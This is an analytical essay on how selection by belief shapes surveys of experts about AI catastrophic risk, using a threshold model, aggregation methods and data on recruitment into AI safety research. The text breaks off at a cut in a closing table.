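# Selection effects on who counts as an expert on AI catastrophic risk

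## The question, the groups asked, and what a selection effect is

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe come largely from surveys of people who work on AI, and they vary a great deal with who answers. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. In an autumn 2023 survey, authors at leading AI conferences gave much lower medians for similar outcomes, 5% or 10% depending on the question's wording (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

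The two surveys were conducted more than two years apart, and AI changed a lot in between. The summit question also covered extinction from any cause, while the questions for AI researchers concerned AI alone and mostly set no deadline. These differences may explain part of the gap, but who joined each group may also matter. People go to a summit on AI safety because they already think the danger is serious. People who publish AI research have mostly chosen to spend their careers making AI better, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected it to kill everyone. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from evidence and how much from who joined each group.

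"AI catastrophe" covers human extinction, permanent loss of human control, and mass death caused by AI. Each survey defines it differently, and the estimates depend on the definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe this century that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

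### Who gets asked

Safety researchers are people whose main work is reducing severe risks from advanced AI, whoever employs them. They know the arguments for danger in detail, and many run experiments to look for it, such as testing whether a model will deceive its users. Builders are people whose main work is making AI systems more capable, in companies or universities. They know how the systems work and what tends to go wrong in making them. Most conference authors are presumably builders, though safety researchers publish at the same venues.

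Superforecasters come from outside the field. They are people chosen for their accuracy on earlier short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics, and they are skilled at turning scattered information into a sensible probability. The term goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of forecasting.

None of these groups is expert in whether AI will end civilisation. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but are not experts in AI. Safety researchers work on the subject closest to the question, but they are also the group most obviously in their jobs because of their beliefs about the risk.

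### What a selection effect is

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when membership of a group or sample depends on the opinion someone wants to measure. Suppose a newcomer to a town asks the regulars at a restaurant how good the food is. People who expected to dislike it never went in, and those who tried it and disliked it didn't come back. The regulars will therefore praise the food more than randomly chosen townspeople would if they had eaten there just as often.

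This can happen even if everyone in the restaurant is honest and a good judge of food. Selection makes the regulars' average opinion a poor guide to the cooking, but that doesn't mean they are wrong, and the food may even be excellent.

In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts, the research group behind the conference-author survey, applies the idea to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. People who are hopeful about fast progress, for reasons that have nothing to do with expertise, are more likely to enter the field, so its forecast dates should be earlier than those of randomly chosen people who became well informed. The right comparison is that hypothetical group, not the general public, which differs from the experts in knowledge as well as in selection. AI Impacts also points out that sorting people by belief creates bias only when some groups supply more of the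 forecasts than others, as AI researchers do.

It isn't always clear which way selection biases estimates of risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that belief in AI's power to change the world is a main motive for becoming an AI researcher. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can rationally think it might go terribly wrong. On this account, selection raises AI researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe, although people usually assume it lowers them.

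Learning is the hardest thing to tell apart from selection. A safety researcher may be worried because years of study turned up reasons to worry, or may have chosen the field because they were already worried. Comparing groups can't settle which explanation is right. Field found, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), that the least concerned of 111 AI experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts, which fits both explanations. Telling them apart would require a record of what the same people thought before they began studying AI safety.

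Financial interest is a different mechanism. The waiter praises the food because the restaurant pays him. Similarly, a builder may own shares in an AI company, and a safety researcher's next grant may depend on funders taking the danger seriously. An opinion driven by financial interest should shift when the pay does, whereas a person who joined out of conviction would keep that conviction after quitting.

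Reticence is a separate problem, in which members of a group say less than they believe. A regular at a restaurant who thinks the soup has got worse may not say so in front of the cook. An anonymous survey helps with reticence but not with selection, because a survey of the regulars still reaches only the regulars. Social pressure can also lead people to overstate their beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that among safety researchers a high "p(doom)", slang for one's personal probability of an AI disaster, has become a way of showing commitment to the cause.

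### Why the experts' skill is hard to check

In most fields, an outsider doesn't need to care why people joined. Surgeons may well choose surgery because they believe in it, but hospitals can count how many of their patients survive. Whether AI risk allows such a check depends on how expert judgement develops.

The standard account of when to trust an expert's intuition comes from Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement fails, and Klein had spent much of his studying people, such as fire commanders, whose intuition works. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A burning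 building gives warning signs before it collapses, and a commander who misreads them soon discovers the mistake. Long-range political forecasting doesn't meet the conditions. Tetlock followed highly educated specialists for years and found that their long-term predictions were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

An expert's skill also varies between tasks in the same field, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Their examples are weather forecasters, who predict temperature and rain well but hail less well, and auditors, who may be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Experts often can't tell where their skill ends, so their confidence is little help to an outsider. Builders quickly learn whether a new model works, safety researchers learn whether an experiment worked, and superforecasters learn how last year's questions turned out, but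 nobody in any of these groups has had feedback on whether advanced AI destroys a civilisation.

The feedback that does exist can mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. AI has a milder version of the problem, since each year without a catastrophe can feel like confirmation to an optimist, even though many worried people also expected no catastrophe in those years.

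Intuition matters even though the case for AI risk rests on explicit argument, because the step from argument to percentage is mostly not explicit. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasoning from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term dangers and tried to persuade one another. They looked for quantitative models and found speculation. Forecasters also have no series of past cases to rely on. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, compares the position to rolling a die without knowing what is written on some of its faces. Ordinary probability deals well with uncertainty about how the die will land but badly with uncertainty about what is on the faces, and he thinks AI risk mostly involves the second kind.

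### Goldman's five tests

A layperson who can't judge the question can still try to judge which experts to trust. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two rival experts: the arguments each gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials from other experts, signs of interest or bias, and past track record.

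He thinks track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. In 2000, for example, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. An expert whose predictions keep passing such checks must know something about the subject. For AI catastrophe, the check either never comes or comes too late to be useful. Nearer questions give a partial record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the contestants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate.

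Even a much longer record might not help, because errors about very rare events barely change a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring rules. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so he gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. Under the Brier score, a standard measure based on squared error, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score.

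Credentials are no better evidence of expertise on catastrophic risk. Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement, in which examiners certify that the candidate has mastered the methods and accepts the propositions they consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning therefore shows that other builders approve of the holder's work on building AI, but not that the holder can judge the risk of extinction. Praise from senior safety researchers has a different weakness, because they passed through the same selection process as the people they praise.

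Novices can at least see the arguments, though they usually can't verify the technical premises. Goldman argues that if one side keeps answering the other's points and the other side never manages a reply, that is some evidence of superior expertise. He warns that quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, because polish can be mistaken for mastery. In this dispute, safety researchers have spent years rehearsing the objections to their view, while many builders have barely encountered the arguments for it, so a safety researcher may win the exchange through practice alone. In the 2022 tournament, both sides had months to argue and could earn money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds.

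The test for interests works up to a point. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. (Selection could explain part of this difference, if companies chose to sponsor studies of drugs that already looked promising.) But the test gives a novice reason to prefer one expert only when the other has more to gain, and on AI risk both sides have something at stake. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole discipline, because the colleagues whom a novice might consult share it.

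That leaves counting heads. Should a thousand worried experts count for more than one? Goldman's answer uses Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim in dispute and X an expert who believes it. X's belief is evidence for H to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

When a second believer, Y, comes along, the first ratio gets multiplied by another:

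P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Suppose X would believe H 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The first ratio is 2, and a listener who started at 10% should move to about 18%. If Y is equally reliable and reached the view independently, the second ratio is also 2, and the listener should move to about 31%. But suppose Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether H is true or not. Then the second ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, and the listener should stay at 18%. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, and the listener should stay at 18% no matter how many of them agree with X.

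He had in mind a guru with devoted followers, but selection by belief can produce the same result without a guru or copying. If a field admitted only people who already believed H, every member would believe H whether it was true or false, and the ratio for each of them would be 1. The informative figure would be how many of the people who had looked seriously at the arguments joined the field, but a survey of members can't measure that. Real fields filter less strictly. Answers at the 2026 summit ran from 5% to 95%, so an outsider can still learn something from a member's opinion. How much depends on how strongly belief decides who gets in.

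## How selection by belief shifts an average

Suppose many people have studied AI catastrophe equally well. They have read the same papers and heard the same arguments, but they still disagree about how likely it is. Lohn's partly hidden die shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. One face certainly has a star, and three more might. A person could reasonably say 1/6 when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, and 4/6 when asked whether one could. Someone who has to give a single probability could defend almost any figure in between, so two people with identical information may choose different ones.

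A small model shows how far a group's average moves when some of these people join it because of the figure they chose.

### The threshold model

The model uses log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), because percentages compress the differences between small probabilities. On this scale 50% is 0, 10% is −2.20, 3% is −3.48 and 1% is −4.60. Doubling the odds always adds 0.69, whether someone moves from 1% to about 2% or from 20% to 33%. The scale also has no upper or lower limit, so a bell curve fits on it.

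Suppose the population's log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a person joins the group only if their own log-odds are above a threshold t. The members' average is then:

mean of members = μ + σ × φ(α) ÷ (1 − Φ(α)), where α = (t − μ) ÷ σ

Here α is the threshold's distance above the population average, in standard deviations. Φ(α) is the share of people below the threshold, so 1 − Φ(α) is the share admitted, and φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at α. Dividing φ(α) by the share admitted gives the distance between the group's average and the population's in standard deviations, and multiplying by σ converts that to log-odds. For a group that admits only people below the threshold, the formula is μ − σ × φ(α) ÷ Φ(α), and neither formula depends on how dangerous AI is.

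Take a population whose median estimate is 3%, so that μ is −3.476, and let σ be 1.5. About two thirds of people then give a figure between 0.7% and 12%. (These numbers are only for illustration.) One group, the worried, takes everyone above 10%:

- The threshold is −2.197, so α = (−2.197 + 3.476) ÷ 1.5 = 0.853.
- The share who get in is 0.197, or about a fifth of the population.
- The curve's height at the bar is 0.277, and 0.277 ÷ 0.197 = 1.408.
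- The members' mean is −3.476 + 1.5 × 1.408 = −1.364, which converts back to 20.4%.

The median member of the top fifth is at about the 90th percentile of the population, 1.290 standard deviations above the mean. This corresponds to log-odds of −1.541, or a probability of 17.6%.

A second group, the unworried, consists of everyone whose estimate is below 5%. That threshold is 0.354 standard deviations above the population's average, so 64% of people qualify. Their mean log-odds are −3.476 − 1.5 × 0.587 = −4.356, or 1.3%, and their median is 1.5%. The remaining sixth of the population, between 5% and 10%, belongs to neither group.

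So the median worried member puts the risk twelve times as high as the median unworried one, though nobody knows more than anybody else and neither group has evidence the other lacks. An outsider who interviewed both groups would probably look for such evidence to explain the gap.

The worried are on average 2.11 above the population average in log-odds, and the unworried only 0.88 below it, because the worried are the smaller and more selective group. AI Impacts reasons in the same way about forecasts of AI progress. It treats the gap between groups as a rough upper limit on the bias, and expects most of the bias to be in the smaller group.

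The gap depends heavily on σ. If people disagreed half as much, with a σ of 0.75, only 4% would put the risk above 10%. The two medians would be about 12% and 2.4%, a fivefold gap. Selection by belief can produce the largest gaps on questions where informed people differ widely, as they do on AI catastrophe.

### A balanced panel

Inviting equal numbers from each side does not recover the population's 3%. If a panel has 100 worried people, all above 10%, and 100 unworried people, all below 5%, its median falls between 5% and 10%, a range that contains none of the members' own estimates. Averaging the log-odds gives (−1.364 − 4.356) ÷ 2 = −2.860, or 5.4%.

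The panel gives the worried and the unworried the same number of seats, although the unworried outnumber the worried by more than three to one in the population. Each worried person therefore has more than three times the weight of an unworried one. One extra member would also be enough to move the median, to 10% or above if that member were worried and to 5% or below if unworried.

Equal numbers from each group would balance the panel if the two cut-offs were equally far from the population's median. To balance a group above 10%, the organisers would need sceptics below about 0.85%, not below 5%. But they could calculate that cut-off only if they already knew the population's median, which the panel was meant to find.

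*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute assembled in spring 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants because they disagreed strongly. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and people in the wider effective altruism community. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The sceptics began with a median of 0.10% and the concerned participants with a median of 25%. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

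The project was meant to find out why the two sides disagreed, and it would be a mistake to treat its results as a joint estimate. The midpoint of the two starting medians is 12.6% when they are averaged as probabilities and 1.8% when they are averaged as log-odds. Such midpoints depend mostly on whom the organisers invited. Had they chosen sceptics with a median of 1% instead of 0.10%, the log-odds midpoint would have tripled to 5.5%.

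### Mean, median and averaged log-odds

If the averaging rule can change the answer sevenfold, perhaps a better rule could undo the selection. In the model, the three usual rules give these results:

| | Whole population | Above 10% | Below 5% | Balanced panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 6.7% | 22.3% | 1.8% | 12.1% |
| Median | 3.0% | 17.6% | 1.5% | between 5% and 10% |
| Averaged log-odds | 3.0% | 20.4% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

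The rules give different results even for the whole population, before any selection. The mean of the probabilities is more than twice the median, because a person at 60% raises the mean much more than a person at 0.1% can lower it. The balanced panel's result differs from the population's under every rule. Its mean and its averaged log-odds are each about 1.8 times what the same rule gives for the population.

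Each way of averaging estimates has a weakness. Suppose nine people say 3% and a tenth says 90%. The mean is 11.7%, the averaged log-odds give 5.2%, and the median is 3%. If the tenth person says one in a billion instead, the mean is 2.7%, still close to what the other nine said, but the averaged log-odds give only 0.5%. The median is 3% in both cases, and it would stay there even if the tenth person had found something important.

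Forecasters have argued for years about whether to average probabilities or log-odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that if one expert is right and nobody can tell which, the sensible estimate is the mean of their probabilities. Averaged log-odds can also fail to add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The same problem could arise in a survey that asked separately about several kinds of AI catastrophe.

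The opposing case is partly about noise. Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that random error near either end of the probability scale has more room to move a forecast towards the middle than towards that end, so it pulls the mean towards 50%. This doesn't affect the median, and arguably doesn't affect averaged log-odds. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, describe a weighted average of log-odds as in a certain sense the best choice for anyone scored by log loss, a penalty that grows without limit for confident mistakes. Commenters on the essay add that medians and averaged log-odds have done better than plain means on resolved questions at Metaculus, a forecasting site. But *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which averaged repeated runs of a forecasting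 system, found that log-odds did not consistently perform best, and it justifies its own use of them only as an empirical preference.

Some forecasters go further and "extremise", which means pushing the average away from 50%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää and colleagues, 2015) explains when this makes sense. If forecasters hold separate pieces of information, each is too cautious because each lacks what the others know, so the combined forecast should be further from 50% than the average. In one of the paper's examples, the best combined forecast is 2/3 when the forecasters' information mostly overlaps and 4/5 when it mostly doesn't. Plain averaging is enough when everyone has the same information, as the people in the threshold model do, so there is no reason to extremise their forecasts. Multiplying the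 balanced panel's log-odds by 1.2 happens to bring it to 3.1%, but this is a coincidence, because the same step leaves the worried group on its own at 16%.

All these arguments concern how to combine the answers of the people in a group. None of the rules uses any information about people outside the group, so none can correct for selection.

### Why more members don't help

Adding people to a survey normally makes it more accurate because their errors cancel. Selection by belief pushes every member's expected error in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove this shift. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) describe the general case, in which a crowd's expected squared error includes its squared bias plus a variance term, and averaging mostly reduces the variance.

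Suppose, in the model, that someone surveys n worried people at random and uses their average log-odds to estimate the population's. The squared bias is 2.113², or 4.46, and the variance is 0.49 ÷ n. The expected squared error is 4.51 with ten people and 4.46 with a thousand. One person picked at random from the whole population would have an expected squared error of 2.25, and is therefore a better guide to what informed people think than any number of worried people.

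Selection also makes the members agree more with one another. The standard deviation among the worried is 0.70, less than half the population's 1.5, so the survey will look precise. A hundred members would give a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 23%, and ten thousand would narrow it to between 20.1% and 20.6%, but both intervals are far above 3%.

Davis-Stober and colleagues found that a biased crowd's average still tends to be more accurate than the estimate of a member picked at random. They confirmed this with data from an experiment in which the researchers had deliberately given sports bettors misleading information. In the threshold model the gain is small. Averaging the estimates of a very large number of worried people cuts the expected squared error by a tenth compared with asking one of them.

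Statisticians have an exact formula for this kind of error, which doesn't assume a bell curve or a threshold. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, write it as:

error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

N is the size of the population, and n is the number of people who answer. σ is the spread of opinion, and ρ is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether their answer ends up in the data. For the whole worried group, ρ is 0.697, the middle factor is 2.019 and σ is 1.5. Their product is 2.11, the same shift as before. If the population and the group both grew tenfold, none of the three factors would change.

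Bradley and colleagues applied the formula to surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, a rare case where official records gave the true figure. A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of US adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points in May 2021. In April, its estimates were no more accurate than those expected from a random sample of fewer than ten people. Another survey, with about 1,000 respondents a week and much more careful recruitment, tracked the official figures well.

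When the population is large, a tiny correlation between people's views and whether they take part is enough to shift the average. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a 60,000-person survey from before the 2024 US presidential election. The correlation between answering the survey and voting for Donald Trump averaged about −0.0044 across the states. For the 4,222 respondents in Texas, where more than 11 million people voted, a correlation of that size means an error of about 11 percentage points. State samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but each was only as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22 voters. The pollsters had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race, but this didn't solve the problem. A panel of AI experts carefully balanced by country, age and employer could be biased in the same way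 if those traits do little to predict who joined out of worry.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who belong to the group behind the Facebook survey, object in *Big data, big problems* that the formula applies only to estimates of a population's average and leaves no room for measurement error, such as respondents misreading a question. They say the survey did well at its stated aim, which was to compare places, times and groups of people. This is a fair point about AI surveys too, since the trend would still be right if selection pushed every year's figure up by the same amount. But relying on that is risky, because the vaccine surveys' errors grew from a few points in January 2021 to 14 or 17 in May. A field that grows quickly may start to recruit different kinds of people, and then its average can move even though nobody in it has changed their mind.

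### Loosening the assumptions

A hard cut-off at 10% is an oversimplification, because people choose careers for many reasons besides their estimate of the risk, such as pay, friends or interest in the technical problems. The model can include these as random noise in each person's decision. The shift is then multiplied by σ ÷ √(σ² + τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise varies as much as opinion does, and a fifth of the population still joins, the members' average falls from 20% to 12%. If it varies three times as much, the average is 5.7%. So even when belief plays a fairly small part in the choice of career, selection by belief can nearly double a group's average estimate.

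What people learn after joining can matter more than what they believed when they joined, depending on how they learn. Under Bayes' rule, evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds if they agree on how strong it is, so it never changes the ratio between two groups' odds. Suppose everyone sees evidence that is ten times as likely if no catastrophe is coming. The worried group's average drops from 20.4% to 2.5%, and the population's drops from 3% to 0.3%, but the odds still differ by a factor of about eight.

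The gap narrows if study replaces the starting opinion instead of adding to it. Someone might join on a hunch, realize it was only a hunch, and form a new view from the research. Suppose the research points to 1%, and people end up giving it three quarters of the weight and their first opinion one quarter. The worried group then arrives at 2.2%, while the whole population would have arrived at 1.3% after the same study. Some selection effect remains, but study has removed most of it.

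Entry by ability differs because it drops the assumption that everyone is equally well informed. Suppose a field admits the most able fifth of the population, regardless of their opinions. If ability and opinion are uncorrelated, the average stays at 3%. If their correlation is 0.3, the members' average is 5.5%. A survey of members would still overstate the population's average. But if members are more worried because they understand the subject better, their 5.5% may be the better estimate of the risk, and adjusting it to 3% would discard what they know. Survey figures alone are not enough to tell whether a field selected for worry or for ability.

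### When selection causes no error

The error formula multiplies three factors, so the error is zero if any one of them is zero. Two of these cases, in which everyone in the population answers or everyone holds the same opinion, are of little practical use here. The useful case is a correlation of zero, which occurs when joining and answering are unrelated to the opinion in question. Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022) observe in *Six Statistical Senses* that people who ignored pollsters in 2016 did not decide by flipping a fair coin. If they had, their silence would have caused no systematic error, however many of them there were.

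The correlation can be zero even when the people who join a field are unrepresentative. If only the most worried fifth and the least worried fifth joined, their average log-odds would still correspond to the population's 3%, but the field would look far more divided than informed people are.

"No error" here means only that the survey reports the population's opinion correctly. In the model, the median view of well-informed people is 3%, and it would be 3% whether catastrophe was certain or impossible. The worried group is far from that median but could still be closer to the truth. Likewise, a perfect poll of everyone who has looked at the die would show how people tend to guess about its hidden faces, but the chance of rolling a star depends on what is on those faces.

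## Who becomes an AI safety researcher

The threshold model treats joining a group as a single step that depends on belief. Real safety researchers take several steps over several years, and hardly any of these involve stating a probability. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a study of the field's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, opens with an imaginary but typical student. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines that outthink people), follows online debates about AI and the future of humanity, and chooses a career in reducing the risk. A student who thought the book was nonsense would have dropped out before choosing that career.

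Several mild filters can together have a large effect on who becomes a safety researcher. Suppose a fifth of the students who meet the arguments about AI risk find them convincing, and these students are twice as likely as the rest to take each of the next four steps: joining a group, applying for training, getting a place and taking a job. Among the students who remain, the ratio of convinced to unconvinced starts at 1 to 4 and doubles at every step, reaching 16 to 4. Four fifths of the people hired would then have found the arguments convincing at the outset, although no single step looked much like a test of belief.

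### Meeting the arguments

In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives figures for the first step. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Eleven percent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the field's best-known pessimists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has heavily influenced the direction of AI safety, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025).

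Sixty per cent of respondents named something that Bergal's team was funding. The team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants and chose whom to ask, so it may have missed people who entered the field on their own. Still, few of the things respondents named look like neutral introductions to the subject. People who run an AI safety group presumably think AI safety matters, as do most of those who keep attending.

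Bergal also collected individual stories, which differ in when the person came to believe that AI safety mattered. One grantmaker had decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, got a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university and took a machine learning degree to prepare for safety work. Another person left a workshop persuaded that AI safety was very important. The first story looks like selection and the last like learning. But Bergal asked only people whose work she thinks is valuable, so her collection leaves out anyone who attended the same workshop and wasn't persuaded.

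### Training, grants and jobs

The most detailed data on any one step come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers. MATS has aimed some of its advertising at AI safety student groups, so it draws on people who have passed the earlier filter. Of the 2,203 applicants to its summer 2026 programme, 804 reached the last stage and 126 (5.7% of all applicants) received offers (MATS, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*).

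MATS openly cares whether applicants are working on safety for the right reasons. Its application form asked them to rank AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how well it matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of the fifth of applicants whose rankings matched best and 3.8% of the fifth whose rankings matched worst. The figures for each fifth imply an average score of about 69 for all applicants and 77 for shortlisted ones, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. If opinions about catastrophe shifted by the same fraction of a standard deviation, the 3% in the threshold model would become about 6%.

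The agreement score measures which risks applicants think matter most, not how likely they think those risks are. Someone who knows the field well will probably both rank the risks in the usual order and write a better application. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* analyzed 791 finalists on the main research track. Given one shortlisted finalist and one who wasn't shortlisted, a skills score picked out the shortlisted one 68% of the time. Adding agreement on risks raised this to about 71%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the apparent preference for people who agree may therefore be a preference for stronger applicants.

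Personal connections can also make selection depend on belief. MATS (2026) found that references from AI safety organisations were the type most strongly associated with selection, and applicants usually need to have spent time among safety researchers to get one. Employers select in a similar way. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. Five of the seven described questions about values that reward familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate has attended and whether they know the vocabulary. One applicant had begun describing the same experience differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about alignment or competence. An organisation that gets 670 applications for one post, as one in the study did, has enough applicants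 to choose people who share its outlook.

There are practical reasons to recruit through personal networks. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a small team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger (*The perils of AI safety's insularity*). *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues also noted the field's reliance on trust and reputation, and warns that a close network can become a monoculture of ideas.

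Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organisations turn to donors who worry about advanced AI. Bergal's team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025. A researcher who suspected that the danger was exaggerated and wanted five years to prove it would probably have to ask the same donors for funding. They might well agree, since a convincing proof would save them a lot of money, but few sceptics are likely to apply.

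The field's popularity may be weakening some of these filters. Applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, and some of the newcomers presumably want interesting work in a fashionable subject. Newer recruits could then be less worried than earlier ones, which would lower the field's average level of concern.

### Who leaves

People whose concern fades have less reason to stay in the field. Suppose a hundred researchers all put the risk at 20%, and several years of study move half of them to 30% and half to 10%, leaving the average at 20%. If half of the less worried group then leave for other work, the average among the 75 who remain is 23%. A survey of the field would make it look as if researchers had grown more worried as they learned more, when the average rose only because some of the less worried ones left.

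How often this happens is unclear. MATS says about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, but the other fifth's views on the risk are unknown. Some safety researchers go to work at AI companies without becoming less worried. Others could leave out of despair, since a researcher whose estimate of the risk rises from 20% to 95% may decide that technical work is hopeless and take up campaigning.

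Someone who stops worrying about AI risk may still stay in the field because their friends, references and salary are there. In a 2025 alumni survey by MATS, which mostly reached the more engaged and successful, 30 respondents credited the fellowship with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. These are most useful for getting a job with another safety employer. In an earlier MATS survey, one alumnus expected that being in the community would make them more likely to aim big life decisions towards AI safety. Doubters who stay would lower the field's average estimate of the risk, if they admit that they worry less.

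### The people at the summit

The 25% median for extinction or permanent disempowerment came from a February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field. Fifty-nine of them agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with half between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

The 5% minimum looks like the threshold model's hard cut-off, since many informed people elsewhere give far lower figures. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 panel, for example, had a median of about 0.1%. But the summit's question was also broader than the panel's, which may explain part of the gap. It included disempowerment, so the 25% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies. Some respondents found disempowerment hard to define. One put extinction below 10% but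 saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad.

The median respondent thought there was an even chance that by 2033 AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Respondents who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Someone who thinks such AI is a century away has little reason to work on its dangers now, so selection may make the summit's forecast dates too early, just as it may make its risk estimates too high.

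The organisers warned that their respondents were self-selected and had probably already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. They also acknowledged that publishing only the answers of people who consented added another bias. When the results came out, one critic went further, saying that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of views common at a few effective altruist offices in Berkeley and Oxford. He thought this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. He also complained that guests had received memos by prominent members of the cluster before being polled on what to prioritise. An organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards that cluster but thought many had answered before reading the memos.

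Another commenter listed five schools of thought outside the cluster: MIRI, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine learning, researchers who study the social and political side of safety, and Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. Inviting more academics would probably have lowered the median, while inviting more people from MIRI and Pause AI would almost certainly have raised it.

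### How much one institute can matter

Estimates of AI risk differed widely by employer in a May 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. On the second question, respondents from MIRI averaged 80% and those from OpenAI about 21%. Excluding respondents from MIRI and those who gave no employer lowered the overall mean from 40% to 28%.

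Nine months earlier, a survey of 75 safety and governance researchers had found a median probability of only 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. One of the 43 people who named an employer in that survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. The questions also differed, so the difference in MIRI's share of respondents can't account for the whole gap.

| Survey | Replies | Outcome | Median | Mean |
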